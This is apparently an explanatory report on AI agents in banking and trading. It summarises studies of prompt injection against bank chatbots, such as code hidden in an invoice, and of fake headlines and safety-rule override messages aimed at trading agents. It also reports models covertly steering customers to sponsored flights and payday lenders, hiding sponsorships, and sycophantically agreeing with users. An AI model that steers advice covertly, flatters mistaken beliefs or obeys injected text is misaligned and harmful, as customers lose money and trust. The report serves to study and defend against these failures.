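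A phishing message from the agent can quote real transactions and appears inside the bank's own app. The attacker may not need the agent to send any data out, because a customer who believes the message will hand over their login details. Bunq's filters missed the attack because the transaction description looked much like ordinary transaction data. Bunq has since fixed the flaw, and Blue41 confirmed that the fix worked.

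In July 2026, Positive Security reported a more direct route through the chatbot of its own business bank. The bank's website treated parts of the chatbot's answers as web code instead of plain text, so an outsider who got code into an answer could run it in the customer's logged-in session. This is an old type of website flaw called cross-site scripting. The testers hid code in an invoice as white text and asked the chatbot to add the payee. When the chatbot repeated the hidden text, the code looked up the user's email address and sent it to an outside server.

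The program could have requested anything else the session allowed. Only the bank's extra identity checks could have stopped an attacker from taking the money. The testers also tried hiding the code in two one-cent transfers, but they typed some of the instructions into the chat themselves, so that test is weaker evidence that a payment alone would have worked. Two days after the report, the bank changed its website to show the chatbot's answers as plain text, a fix that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

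Both companies sell security services, so they have a reason to publicise such flaws, but both banks made changes in response to the findings. Testers writing in Retail Banker International described a similar weakness. In a simulated attack, they worked out that a chatbot was connected to a database, hid database commands in their messages and triggered queries they were not authorised to make.

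### The test of 24 banking assistants

Leal, a researcher at the technology company TELUS Digital, gave 24 general-purpose models the role of a bank's customer-service assistant and tried to attack them. *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) reports attack success rates of 1% to 64%. EIN Presswire's *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026), a press release for a forthcoming report, misreports these figures as "data leak rates" from a January 2026 test of 24 AI banking assistants. The rates include successful attacks of any kind, not only data leaks, and the models were not the assistants of 24 banks.

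A later edition of the test included attacks about self-harm and terrorism as well as private data, according to TELUS Digital (2026). The company also counted an answer as a failure if the model refused a request but went on to discuss it. Leal doesn't give a separate rate for leaks or describe the method in enough detail to calculate one, so a bank cannot use the test to estimate how often its assistant would reveal customers' records. One of his examples of "sensitive leakage" was a set of customer testimonials that the model had made up.

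### Leaks without an attacker

A bank's agent may serve thousands of customers at once, and software outside the model has to keep their conversations separate. If that software attaches the wrong account to a conversation, the model will summarise another customer's payments as if they belonged to the customer it is serving. An incident in March 2023 exposed some ChatGPT users' chat history, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026). A similar failure at a bank could reveal customers' salaries, debts and medical bills.

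Systems that divide work among several agents also make extra copies of the data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. It listed the private details that each task required and counted a leak whenever any other private detail appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in shared memory. By this standard, an agent handling a dispute over one card payment would leak data if it forwarded the customer's whole statement to another agent.

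When several agents divided the work, private details leaked into the final answer in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7% and into messages between agents in 68.8%. Overall, 68.9% of runs leaked through at least one of these channels, so a bank that checked only the final answers would have missed about three-fifths of the leaking runs. Single agents leaked private details in their final answers more often, in 43.2% of runs, so dividing the work reduced leaks in final answers but allowed them in shared memory and messages between agents.

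The five models date from 2024, and most of the internal leaks would do no immediate harm because the data stayed inside the system. But each unnecessary copy gives an intruder or a hijacked agent another place to find the data.

Logs, the records that software keeps of its activity, can also expose customers' financial data. A bank needs them to investigate disputed payments, but a log that stores every message in full creates a second copy of that data, which any employee or supplier with access to the log can read. The bank could reduce this exposure by masking account numbers and deleting details that investigations don't need.

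Careless code can also expose access keys, which are passwords that programs use to log in to other services. Wang and Saxena found this flaw in two of the seven trading-agent designs whose code they audited. FinAgent prints the key for its market-data service in its ordinary output, which operators often save in logs. If FinRobot fails to download a company's official filing, one of its tools can pass the model an error message containing the download service's key. An injected instruction could then make the agent repeat the key to an outsider.

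Both keys give access to data services, and none of the seven releases contains code for placing orders, so a thief would gain a data subscription rather than access to anyone's shares. The danger would be much greater if a developer connected one of these designs to a broker and handled the broker's key the same way.

### Data that goes to an AI supplier

A bank that uses another company's model over the internet sends that company every account detail the model reads. A contract can limit how long the company keeps the data and forbid it from training models on the data. Staff who use an unapproved service bypass those protections.

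On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that an employee had used an unapproved AI app to process customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Two days later, the bank's parent company decided that the volume and sensitivity of the data made the incident serious enough to require public disclosure. It filed a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on 11 May. The company did not disclose how many customers were affected or which app the employee had used.

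The bank later said it had reached the app's supplier before a model could train on the data (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*). That matters because models can sometimes reproduce text they were trained on. The supplier had still received the records. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the employee uploaded the data and no hostile text was involved.

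### Shared passwords and permissioned connections

Customers can also expose their data when they connect their own agents to a bank. A budgeting agent may need to read only last month's card payments, but a customer who shares a password gives it access to the whole account. With a permissioned connection, the customer logs in with the bank and chooses what to share. The bank then issues the agent a digital key that works only for the agreed purpose.

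| | Shared password | Permissioned connection |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Everything the customer can see | The accounts and details that the customer agreed to share |
| What the agent can do | Anything the customer can do, unless the bank asks for another check | Only the agreed actions, which may be limited to reading |
| What the bank sees | A login that may look like the customer's own | A request from an identified company |
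| How the customer ends access | By changing the password | By cancelling that connection |
| What a thief gets from the agent's supplier | A password that may also work elsewhere | A limited key that the bank can cancel |

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) describes unrecognised agents in customers' accounts. Banks can't easily limit these agents, and some developers deliberately make agents harder to recognise. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that at least six agents in a research index use methods designed to imitate human browsing and get past anti-bot protections.

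Consumer assistants increasingly connect to financial accounts with the customer's permission. ChatGPT can now connect to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, according to EIN Presswire. Even an authorized connection can share too much. An agent doesn't need two years of payments from every account to tell a customer what last month's groceries cost. A narrower connection may still let in hostile text, because the transactions the agent is allowed to read include payment references written by other people.

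### What a thief can do with the data

The names, birth dates and Social Security numbers in the Community Bank case would help a thief impersonate a customer, because lenders often use these details to check identity. A thief might open a credit card in the victim's name or persuade a call centre to change the phone number on an account. In Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC’s Radar*, Andrew Hoog of Board Cybersecurity called the combination "a full identity-theft starter kit". The risk lasts longer than with a stolen card number, which a bank can replace within days, because a customer can't change their date of birth.

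A thief can use a customer's transaction history for targeted fraud. A caller who can name someone's last three purchases sounds like someone from the bank's fraud department. Regular payments reveal the names of the customer's landlord and builder, the usual amounts and the dates when money is due. A thief could use those details to write a false invoice that would be hard for either a person or an agent to detect.

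Criminals can use stolen data in these ways however they obtained it. In *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches*, Abdullahi (October 2026) reported on breaches that had exposed loan systems and leaked customer data, raising the risk of phishing and fraud. South Korea was investigating the suspected use of AI in the breaches, not a leak by a bank's own agent. But a customer waiting to hear about a loan would find it easy to believe a caller who knew the details of the application.

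## Can an agent's financial advice be turned against the customer?

An agent's advice can cost a customer money even if the agent makes no transactions itself. If it recommends an expensive fund and the customer buys it, the bank's payment checks will not flag the purchase, because the customer authorised it. The customer may not notice that the investment is poor for years, whereas a stolen payment appears on the next statement.

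Bad advice has four main causes. Outsiders can plant content that the agent will read, and the firm running the agent can steer customers towards products that earn the firm money. The model can also agree with whatever the customer already believes, or it can be wrong or biased. A tester can seldom identify the cause from a single bad answer, but can often find it by changing one detail, asking again many times and comparing the answers.

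| Cause | Who gains | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content | An outside seller | The recommendation changes when the tester removes pages that the seller wrote or influenced |
| Commercial steering | The firm running the agent, or its advertisers | The agent favours whichever product has a sponsor, even when the tester assigns sponsors at random |
| Agreement with the customer | A firm that wants satisfied users, if anyone | Customers who differ only in their opinions about the market get opposite advice |
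| Error or built-in bias | Some companies, by accident | The advice ignores facts that should matter, or favours the same products with no sponsor and no web search |

### Pages written to win over the agent

An agent that compares savings products often searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search engines. With generative engine optimisation, they rewrite content so that a language model is more likely to find it, cite it or recommend the product it describes.

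Suppose the seller of a five-year bond with a heavy exit charge publishes a "guide to safe savings". The guide quotes experts, cites statistics and mentions the charge only as a "commitment feature". An agent might repeat the guide's praise for the bond and leave out the charge. The guide contains no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would have nothing to detect.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research in which authoritative language, quotations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in AI answers. It also cites industry reports that firms already tune their content to influence chatbots. A seller may not even need a website, because AI answers also cite content posted by ordinary users. In another study the paper describes, such content made up about 30% of the citations in answers to political questions,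 though the share for financial questions could be quite different.

*SafeGEO* (2026) tests whether rewritten pages make agents recommend worse products, since a product's visibility is harmless if the product is good. Each test case includes a customer's question, a shortlist of products, source pages and a rating of how well each product serves the customer. The 22 types of attack change a page's facts, make its claims look better supported or use wording aimed at the model.

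Older defences catch only some of this. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reports that AI search engines filter out traditional search spam, but manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still works. The paper's defence first moves suspect pages down the list of sources, then limits how the model uses any that remain. An agent that gives financial advice has a simpler protection for charges and interest rates, which it can take from official product documents instead of marketing pages.

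### When the firm has something to sell

A firm that runs an agent can steer its advice directly, because it writes the agent's standing instructions. General assistants have also begun to carry advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google places ads above, below and in some markets inside its AI search summaries, while Microsoft keeps them separate from Copilot's answers. Promotion within the advice is much harder to spot than a separate ad, which customers can learn to skip.

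In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but left them a choice. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it in 28% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%.

In a second test, the customer had already picked an airline with no sponsorship deal. The models often brought up a sponsored flight, and hid the sponsorship in an average of 65% of those cases. They did not state false facts about either flight, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have exposed the steering. The size of the firm's commission affected the models' behavior less consistently than the price difference as a share of the customer's wealth. The models seem to have been following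 a hint from the firm more than calculating its profit.

In another test, a customer in serious money trouble asked for advice. The model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of cases, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models mentioned payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against the loans would also have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are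 too few to support that estimate, but even a 10% overcount would leave the rates very high.

The same researchers found a simple defence for the flight recommendations. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models. Someone choosing a fund could likewise ask for a table of total yearly charges before asking for a recommendation. The method helps only if the table includes a better product, and it does little for someone who needs to be told not to take out a payday loan at all.

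Firms can also steer an answer without putting anything in the instructions. *AdSteer* (2026) describes software that changes the probabilities of a model's next words as it writes, with a separate control that turns the promotion on and off. The paper concludes that sponsored content no longer has to reduce the quality of the response. But quality here does not include what the customer ends up paying, so a well-written response can still recommend an expensive fund. An auditor who read only the agent's instructions would miss this kind of steering, so audits also need to test the answers.

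### Agents that agree with the customer

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Models therefore learn to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A customer might write, "Chip shares can only go up, so how should I split my savings between them?" A sycophantic agent would suggest a split among chip companies, whereas a good adviser would first question the premise and ask whether the customer could afford to lose the money.

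*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial tasks done by agents. Performance fell modestly at most when a user disputed a correct answer, but most models failed when given information about the user's preferences that contradicted the correct answer. If that result carries over to advice, an agent that keeps a correct answer when the customer disputes it may still be misled by its own notes on the customer's preferences.

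An agent should respect a customer's wish to avoid tobacco companies or large losses, but it should not endorse a mistaken belief that a share is safe. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) argues that a system that keeps confirming an investor's beliefs does active harm. The paper's design starts from the customer's actual portfolio and warns customers when they drift from their own stated rules.

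Training a model to disagree more often would not be enough, because models can also be too resistant to changing their answers. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) reviews research in which models favored evidence that supported what they had learned in training, even when most of the evidence they were given contradicted it. An agent could therefore give in to a customer who is wrong and also ignore new bad news about a company well covered in its training data.

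### Errors and built-in preferences

A model can favour certain investments even without a sponsor, perhaps because its training text discusses some companies far more than others. For *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Zhi, Zhang and colleagues sent 16,200 requests for investment advice to seven models, five times each. The requests varied in budget, investment length, risk tolerance and market conditions. The researchers measured the concentration of recommendations with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends all products equally and approaches 1 when a few products get nearly all the recommendations.

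The average score for the amounts invested was 0.94. Apple and Microsoft were consistent favourites, and prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it. An adviser who put nearly every client into the same cheap, broad fund would also score highly and might serve them well, so a high score doesn't prove that the advice is bad. The preference for a few individual shares is harder to defend, because a beginner who follows it takes a risk that a broad fund would spread.

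Models also differ by country and by supplier. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which US-trained models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms because of gaps in their training data. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama models have significantly different default risk profiles. A bank's choice of supplier could therefore affect how much risk its customers take, even if the bank doesn't intend it.

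Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined whether models use the facts customers give them. They invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each portfolio from the client's details, and calculated how much each detail contributed to the prediction. They did not mark the portfolios right or wrong, because reasonable advisers would disagree about which was best.

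Squaring each client detail's share of the total contribution and adding the squares measures how far the advice depends on a few details. The score is 1 when a single detail decides everything and 1/*k* when *k* details count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the share of the portfolio it put into equities (company shares). On most of the models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income counted for very little. The newer GPT-5.4 used the client's details more evenly. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but on three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

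An agent may also misunderstand what the customer wants. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people to play investors with set preferences and talk to an agent running on a small Llama model. The agent identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For an investor who liked taking risks, it identified 53%, compared with 89% for the expert. Some participants confused financial terms, and the model sometimes made up preferences.

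The participants then discussed four shares with the agent and ranked them. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, scoring perfect agreement as 1, no relationship as 0 and the reverse order as −1. The average score was 0.48 when the agent had correctly identified more than half of the preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, so participants in the latter group tended to prefer the wrong shares. The average was 0.11 when the agent had no information about the investor, which suggests that a misunderstanding can do more harm than generic advice.

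### Do customers notice, and do they follow?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested covert steering on 2,012 people. Each person chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

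| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

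The last column is an average accuracy score, which counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The labels and warning improved detection, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to rule out chance. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker and much harder to notice. These results count against any rule that relies on a "sponsored" label alone.

People may take more care with their savings than with choosing a book because more is at stake, but few savers can judge a fund from its description the way readers can judge a book. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants placed about as much trust in an agent that knew nothing about them as in one that tailored its advice. They were also more willing to use an outgoing agent than a more reserved one, although the outgoing agent gave worse advice. The study was small, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't use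 customer satisfaction to measure the quality of advice.

People follow AI investment advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation and could revise their allocation. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their allocation, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

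Neither recommendation in that experiment was manipulated, and both came from models current in 2024. The result still implies that a customer's own judgment limits the damage from bad advice but does not prevent it.

### What a fund charging 1% more would cost

Suppose a customer has £10,000 to invest for 20 years. Two funds hold the same shares, but a steered agent recommends the one that charges an extra 1% a year. Assume the cheaper fund grows by 6% a year after charges and the more expensive one by 5%, ignoring tax and inflation.

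- The cheaper fund grows to £10,000 × 1.06²⁰, or about £32,070.
- The dearer fund grows to £10,000 × 1.05²⁰, or about £26,530.
- The advice costs the customer about £5,540, which is 17% of the final sum and a quarter of the investment gain.

The gap after the first year is only £100, which normal market movements in a single week could easily hide. The percentage lost barely depends on the assumed growth. With returns of 4% and 3%, it would be about 18%. The loss would be smaller, at 10%, for a customer who instead invested £2,400 at the end of each year, because the later payments spend less time in the more expensive fund. That customer would finish with about £79,360 rather than £88,290.

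A customer who followed the advice only in part would lose less. If they put only 37% of the original £10,000 into the more expensive fund, matching the average effect that Choi and colleagues measured, the cost would be about £2,050. The higher charge could be worth paying if that fund reliably earned at least 1% a year more before charges, but it would not do so if it held the same shares as the cheaper fund.

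### How agents compare with human advisers

Many people have no financial adviser, so even imperfect advice could help them. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of US and UK adults said they used language models for financial guidance. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then sent versions of these to GPT-5.2. They simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers every year from age 22.

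Their benchmark was life-cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest to keep their spending fairly steady throughout life. Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to that standard than their actual behaviour did. Nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They mostly held broad share funds, and from about 45 they gradually moved money out of shares. The researchers found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

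The advice also had weaknesses. It relied on round numbers, let portfolios drift as prices changed and led people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid the cut. GPT-5.2 also recommended a smaller share of broad equity funds to women than to men. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in the requests.

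These results come from a model that had no sponsor and was not exposed to hostile web pages, so they show what an agent could offer if nobody biased its advice. Choukhmane and colleagues point to research showing that human advisers are often expensive, can give poor advice and may have conflicts of interest, such as earning more from some products than others. A human adviser on commission could also recommend the more expensive fund in the example above.

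A regulator can test an agent by asking it the same question thousands of times and changing only the sponsor or the customer's gender, which would be impractical with a human adviser. But one fault in a popular model can affect millions of customers, and similar advice to that many people could also move markets.

### What a duty to act in the customer's interest would mean

A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to put the client's interests before its own. A narrower rule, suitability, requires a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances. Ross and Lo list risk tolerance, age, income, the length of the investment and the need for ready cash as facts that a suitable recommendation must reflect together. The duty would have to fall on the firm behind the agent, because software can't pay compensation. In practice, the firm would need to make sure that its agent does the following:

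- **Asks before advising.** The agent collects the relevant facts, resolves contradictions and declines to recommend a product if something important is missing.
- **Compares products fairly.** It shows the total charges and any cheaper equivalent, and the firm's commission has no effect on the ranking.
- **Disagrees when necessary.** It follows the customer's goals but corrects false beliefs about the investments.
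- **Keeps a record.** The firm stores the agent's sources, instructions and sponsorship deals so that an auditor can repeat the advice with one of them changed.

Telling the agent to put the customer first would not be enough. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often in over 90% of cases. A detailed prompt that Choukhmane and colleagues used to ask for advice in the user's best interest led to steadier spending, but the model still let portfolios drift.

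The training that helps an agent resist prompt injection, such as malicious instructions in an invoice, can also work against the customer if the firm's instructions promote a sponsor. A firm with a duty to its customers would therefore have to keep such promotions out of the agent's instructions and check the agent's recommendations for signs of steering.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that regulators could add questions about technological competence to the questionnaires that EU investment firms give their clients. The answers could help a firm decide which customers need a human check before they act on an agent's advice. Confident answers would be a poor reason to give a customer less protection, because even people who had seen a warning and labels in the book experiment often failed to recognise the steering.

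## How does a single trading agent go wrong?

A customer can ignore bad advice, but a trading agent with approvals turned off acts on its own conclusions. A false story can therefore lead it to place an order before anyone has read the story.

In published tests, trading agents have sold whole positions because of fake headlines, lost track of the shares they held and broken their firm's rules. In these simulations, some successful attacks caused no financial loss, while one wiped out 61% of an account in a month. A simple cap on positions would have limited that loss, but researchers who audited the code of seven published designs found no such cap outside the model.

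### How a typical design works

TradingAgents, a free program with more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, imitates the staff of a trading firm. Language models play all the roles. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Analysts each read one kind of material, such as news, social media, company accounts or prices, and write a report.
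2. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing that the price will rise and the other that it will fall.
3. Traders with different appetites for risk propose to buy, sell or hold.
4. Risk managers compare the proposal with the limits on the portfolio and make the final decision.

A false story usually enters at the first stage, where tools bring in outside text. The later stages work largely from other models' summaries, so a trader may receive a confidently worded claim from the news report without any sign that it came from one anonymous post.

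Attackers can also poison an agent's memory, because many designs save past trades and the lessons drawn from them. Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven code releases they audited store such material without checking it. In TradingAgents, the model's text can imitate the marker that separates entries in the decision log. An attacker who influenced that text could therefore forge a past decision and a lesson for future trades.

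Because of all this discussion, TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. That delay hardly matters to someone who trades once a week, but in a crash, an agent that has to finish a debate before it can stop trading may stop too late.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs with a framework called FARSIGHT, which covers four kinds of protection against market stress and five against attack. No design earned full marks for any of the market-stress protections. None of the papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the model, or combines a check on where a news item came from with confirmation from a second source.

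Eight designs received partial credit for handling news, mostly because they combine several opinions through voting, ranking or debate. These methods can filter out noise, but they offer little protection against a plausible lie that every analyst has read. A low rating means only that the paper does not describe a protection, and a company that built a product from the design could have added one.

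In the code audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each of the seven releases three times, and the researchers checked its findings with a separate pattern search and by reading the cited code. None of the releases has code outside the model that enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an order to sell once the price falls to a set level). In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes in its report.

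None of the releases can place orders, so the missing limits could not have directly cost anyone money. If someone connected one to a real account, a US broker would still have to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, but those limits may be far higher than the customer can afford to lose.

Some protections described for these agents are also missing or inactive. QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. FinMem's cautious mode is inactive, and ContestTrade never runs the contest meant to select its best-performing agents.

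Wang and Saxena compare this unused code with the failure of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. One of its servers reactivated code for a function the firm had abandoned years earlier. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. No attacker or language model was involved, and nothing outside the trading logic stopped the orders.

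### Three models and a fake headline

Wang and Saxena tested how three models would trade by giving them 108 market snapshots, three times each. Every snapshot described a holding of 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. The recent price change took one of nine values, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and the position was either new or already down 3%. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts.

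When the headline was present, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 100%. They nearly always sold all 300 shares. None of the three is among the strongest models of December 2026, whose exact rates may differ.

Without the headline, the models behaved very differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the position was already losing money.
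- Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The wording of the headline mattered less. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's profit forecast. Adding analysts' summaries and a risk manager's plea for caution to the prompt did not prevent the sales.

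Selling on a rumour can be sensible even when the rumour is probably false. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the typical price fall after news of an SEC investigation at 6.5%. Suppose an agent can sell before that fall, and selling on a false report costs 1% in fees and missed recovery. If *p* is the chance that the report is true, selling pays on average when 6.5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 13%.

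A cautious trader might therefore sell some shares while checking the story. The test shows that the models would sell the whole position because of an unsourced report, but they had no tool for checking it, so we can't tell whether they would have used one. If many agents sold at once, they could also push down the price they received, a problem that Wang and Saxena examined in a simulated market.

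### Four real hoaxes, replayed

Wang and Saxena then tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a technology company, erased $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to report explosions at the White House. The other two were a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account in 2022 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023.

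The table shows how often each model sold. The AP tweet results are from a version in which the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President".

| Hoax | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, name changed | 99% | 96% | Nearly always held |
| Pentagon report | 99% | 90% | Nearly always held |
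| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release and usually sold on the unsourced SEC report. Its caution seems to depend on the kind of story, so a firm could not rely on it as a general check.

Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet included Obama's name, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. With the name removed, it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event from its training data without judging whether the claim was credible, and such recognition would not help it with a new hoax.

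Checking the name of the source would probably not have stopped these hoaxes. They came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, all of which could look legitimate to an agent. Checking a second, independent source would have been more useful.

### Why false news can work better than hidden commands

A trading agent may ignore an injected instruction to abandon its strategy but still act on false market information that fits the strategy. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested both attacks on a simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. The agent followed price trends in 15 US stocks. Across 3,750 runs, false market information changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions.

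The gap is partly an artefact of the design, because the agent had no tools and attacks that tried to misuse tools had little chance of succeeding. Excluding those attacks, the success rate for injected instructions rises to about 16%, but false information is still almost four times as effective.

Two messages of about 30 words worked every time on all 15 stocks. One said that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Removing a cue such as a named source or the word "BREAKING" could cut the success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same. Rejecting every message with such cues would also block genuine news.

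A false report of an SEC investigation changed only 29% of decisions in this test, far fewer than in the FARSIGHT test. The likely reason is that the FARSIGHT models already held shares they could sell. The agent in this test usually held none, so bad news often confirmed its plan to do nothing. False good news was more effective because it could prompt a purchase. An invented report of strong earnings worked 71% of the time, compared with 22% for a report of weak earnings.

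Stronger models did not solve the problem. GPT-4o resisted some attacks completely, but invented events still changed its decisions 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Both models are now old. Wang and Saxena argue that cheap, fast models are the realistic choice for retail traders, who may need many quick decisions a day. That argument is weaker for people who trade rarely, since they have time to wait for a better model's answer.

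Success rates also depend on the attack and the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes AutoRedTrader, which writes false financial news and revises it after seeing how an agent responds. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

### Does a team of agents help?

If one analyst agent accepts a false story, the rest of the team might still reject it. Na and colleagues tested this with five assets (Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple) over 61 trading days in early 2026. They attacked one role at a time in a team running on GPT-4.1 and counted how often the final decision changed to the one the attacker wanted.

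| Role attacked | Method | Success when the goal was to sell | Success when the goal was to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, 10% of the total | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Hidden instructions in 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Instructions to argue for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | A replaced objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A message overriding its safety rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

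The attacks required different levels of access, so these figures cannot be used to rank the roles by weakness. Anyone can post a false story, but changing the risk manager's input requires access to the system's internals. The risk manager's result still shows a design mistake. The role meant to enforce the limits also made the final decision, so no later step could catch its errors.

In a separate comparison, Na and colleagues replaced the final decision-maker with a majority vote among three analysts. False news aimed at causing a sale succeeded only 0.7% of the time, because the two honest analysts usually outvoted the compromised one. False news aimed at causing a purchase succeeded 44.2% of the time, because on many days an honest analyst already favoured buying and the attacker needed only one more vote.

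The evidence conflicts on whether a central decision-maker protects a system of agents from attack. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, sending reports to a central decision-maker cut the attack success rate to 9%, while debate among equals left it at 74%. Na and colleagues found that a central decision-maker was often the weakest arrangement on GPT-4.1. The two studies used different agents and attacks, so a firm would have to test its own system before relying on either design.

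### How much money do the attacks lose?

An attack can change a trading agent's decision without causing a loss. Na and colleagues calculated the effect of changing one day's decision in a $100,000 portfolio. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but reduced the final value by an average of $43 per attempt. The typical successful attack cost nothing because it did not change what the portfolio held. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the portfolio holds no shares and the agent cannot bet on a price fall.

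Changing a single day's news can also have lasting effects. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading program that combined price forecasts with headline scores from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. The program was simpler than a full agent because FinBERT only scored the headlines and ordinary software chose the trades. It returned 19.2% in a 14-month simulation with $1 million and ten large US stocks.

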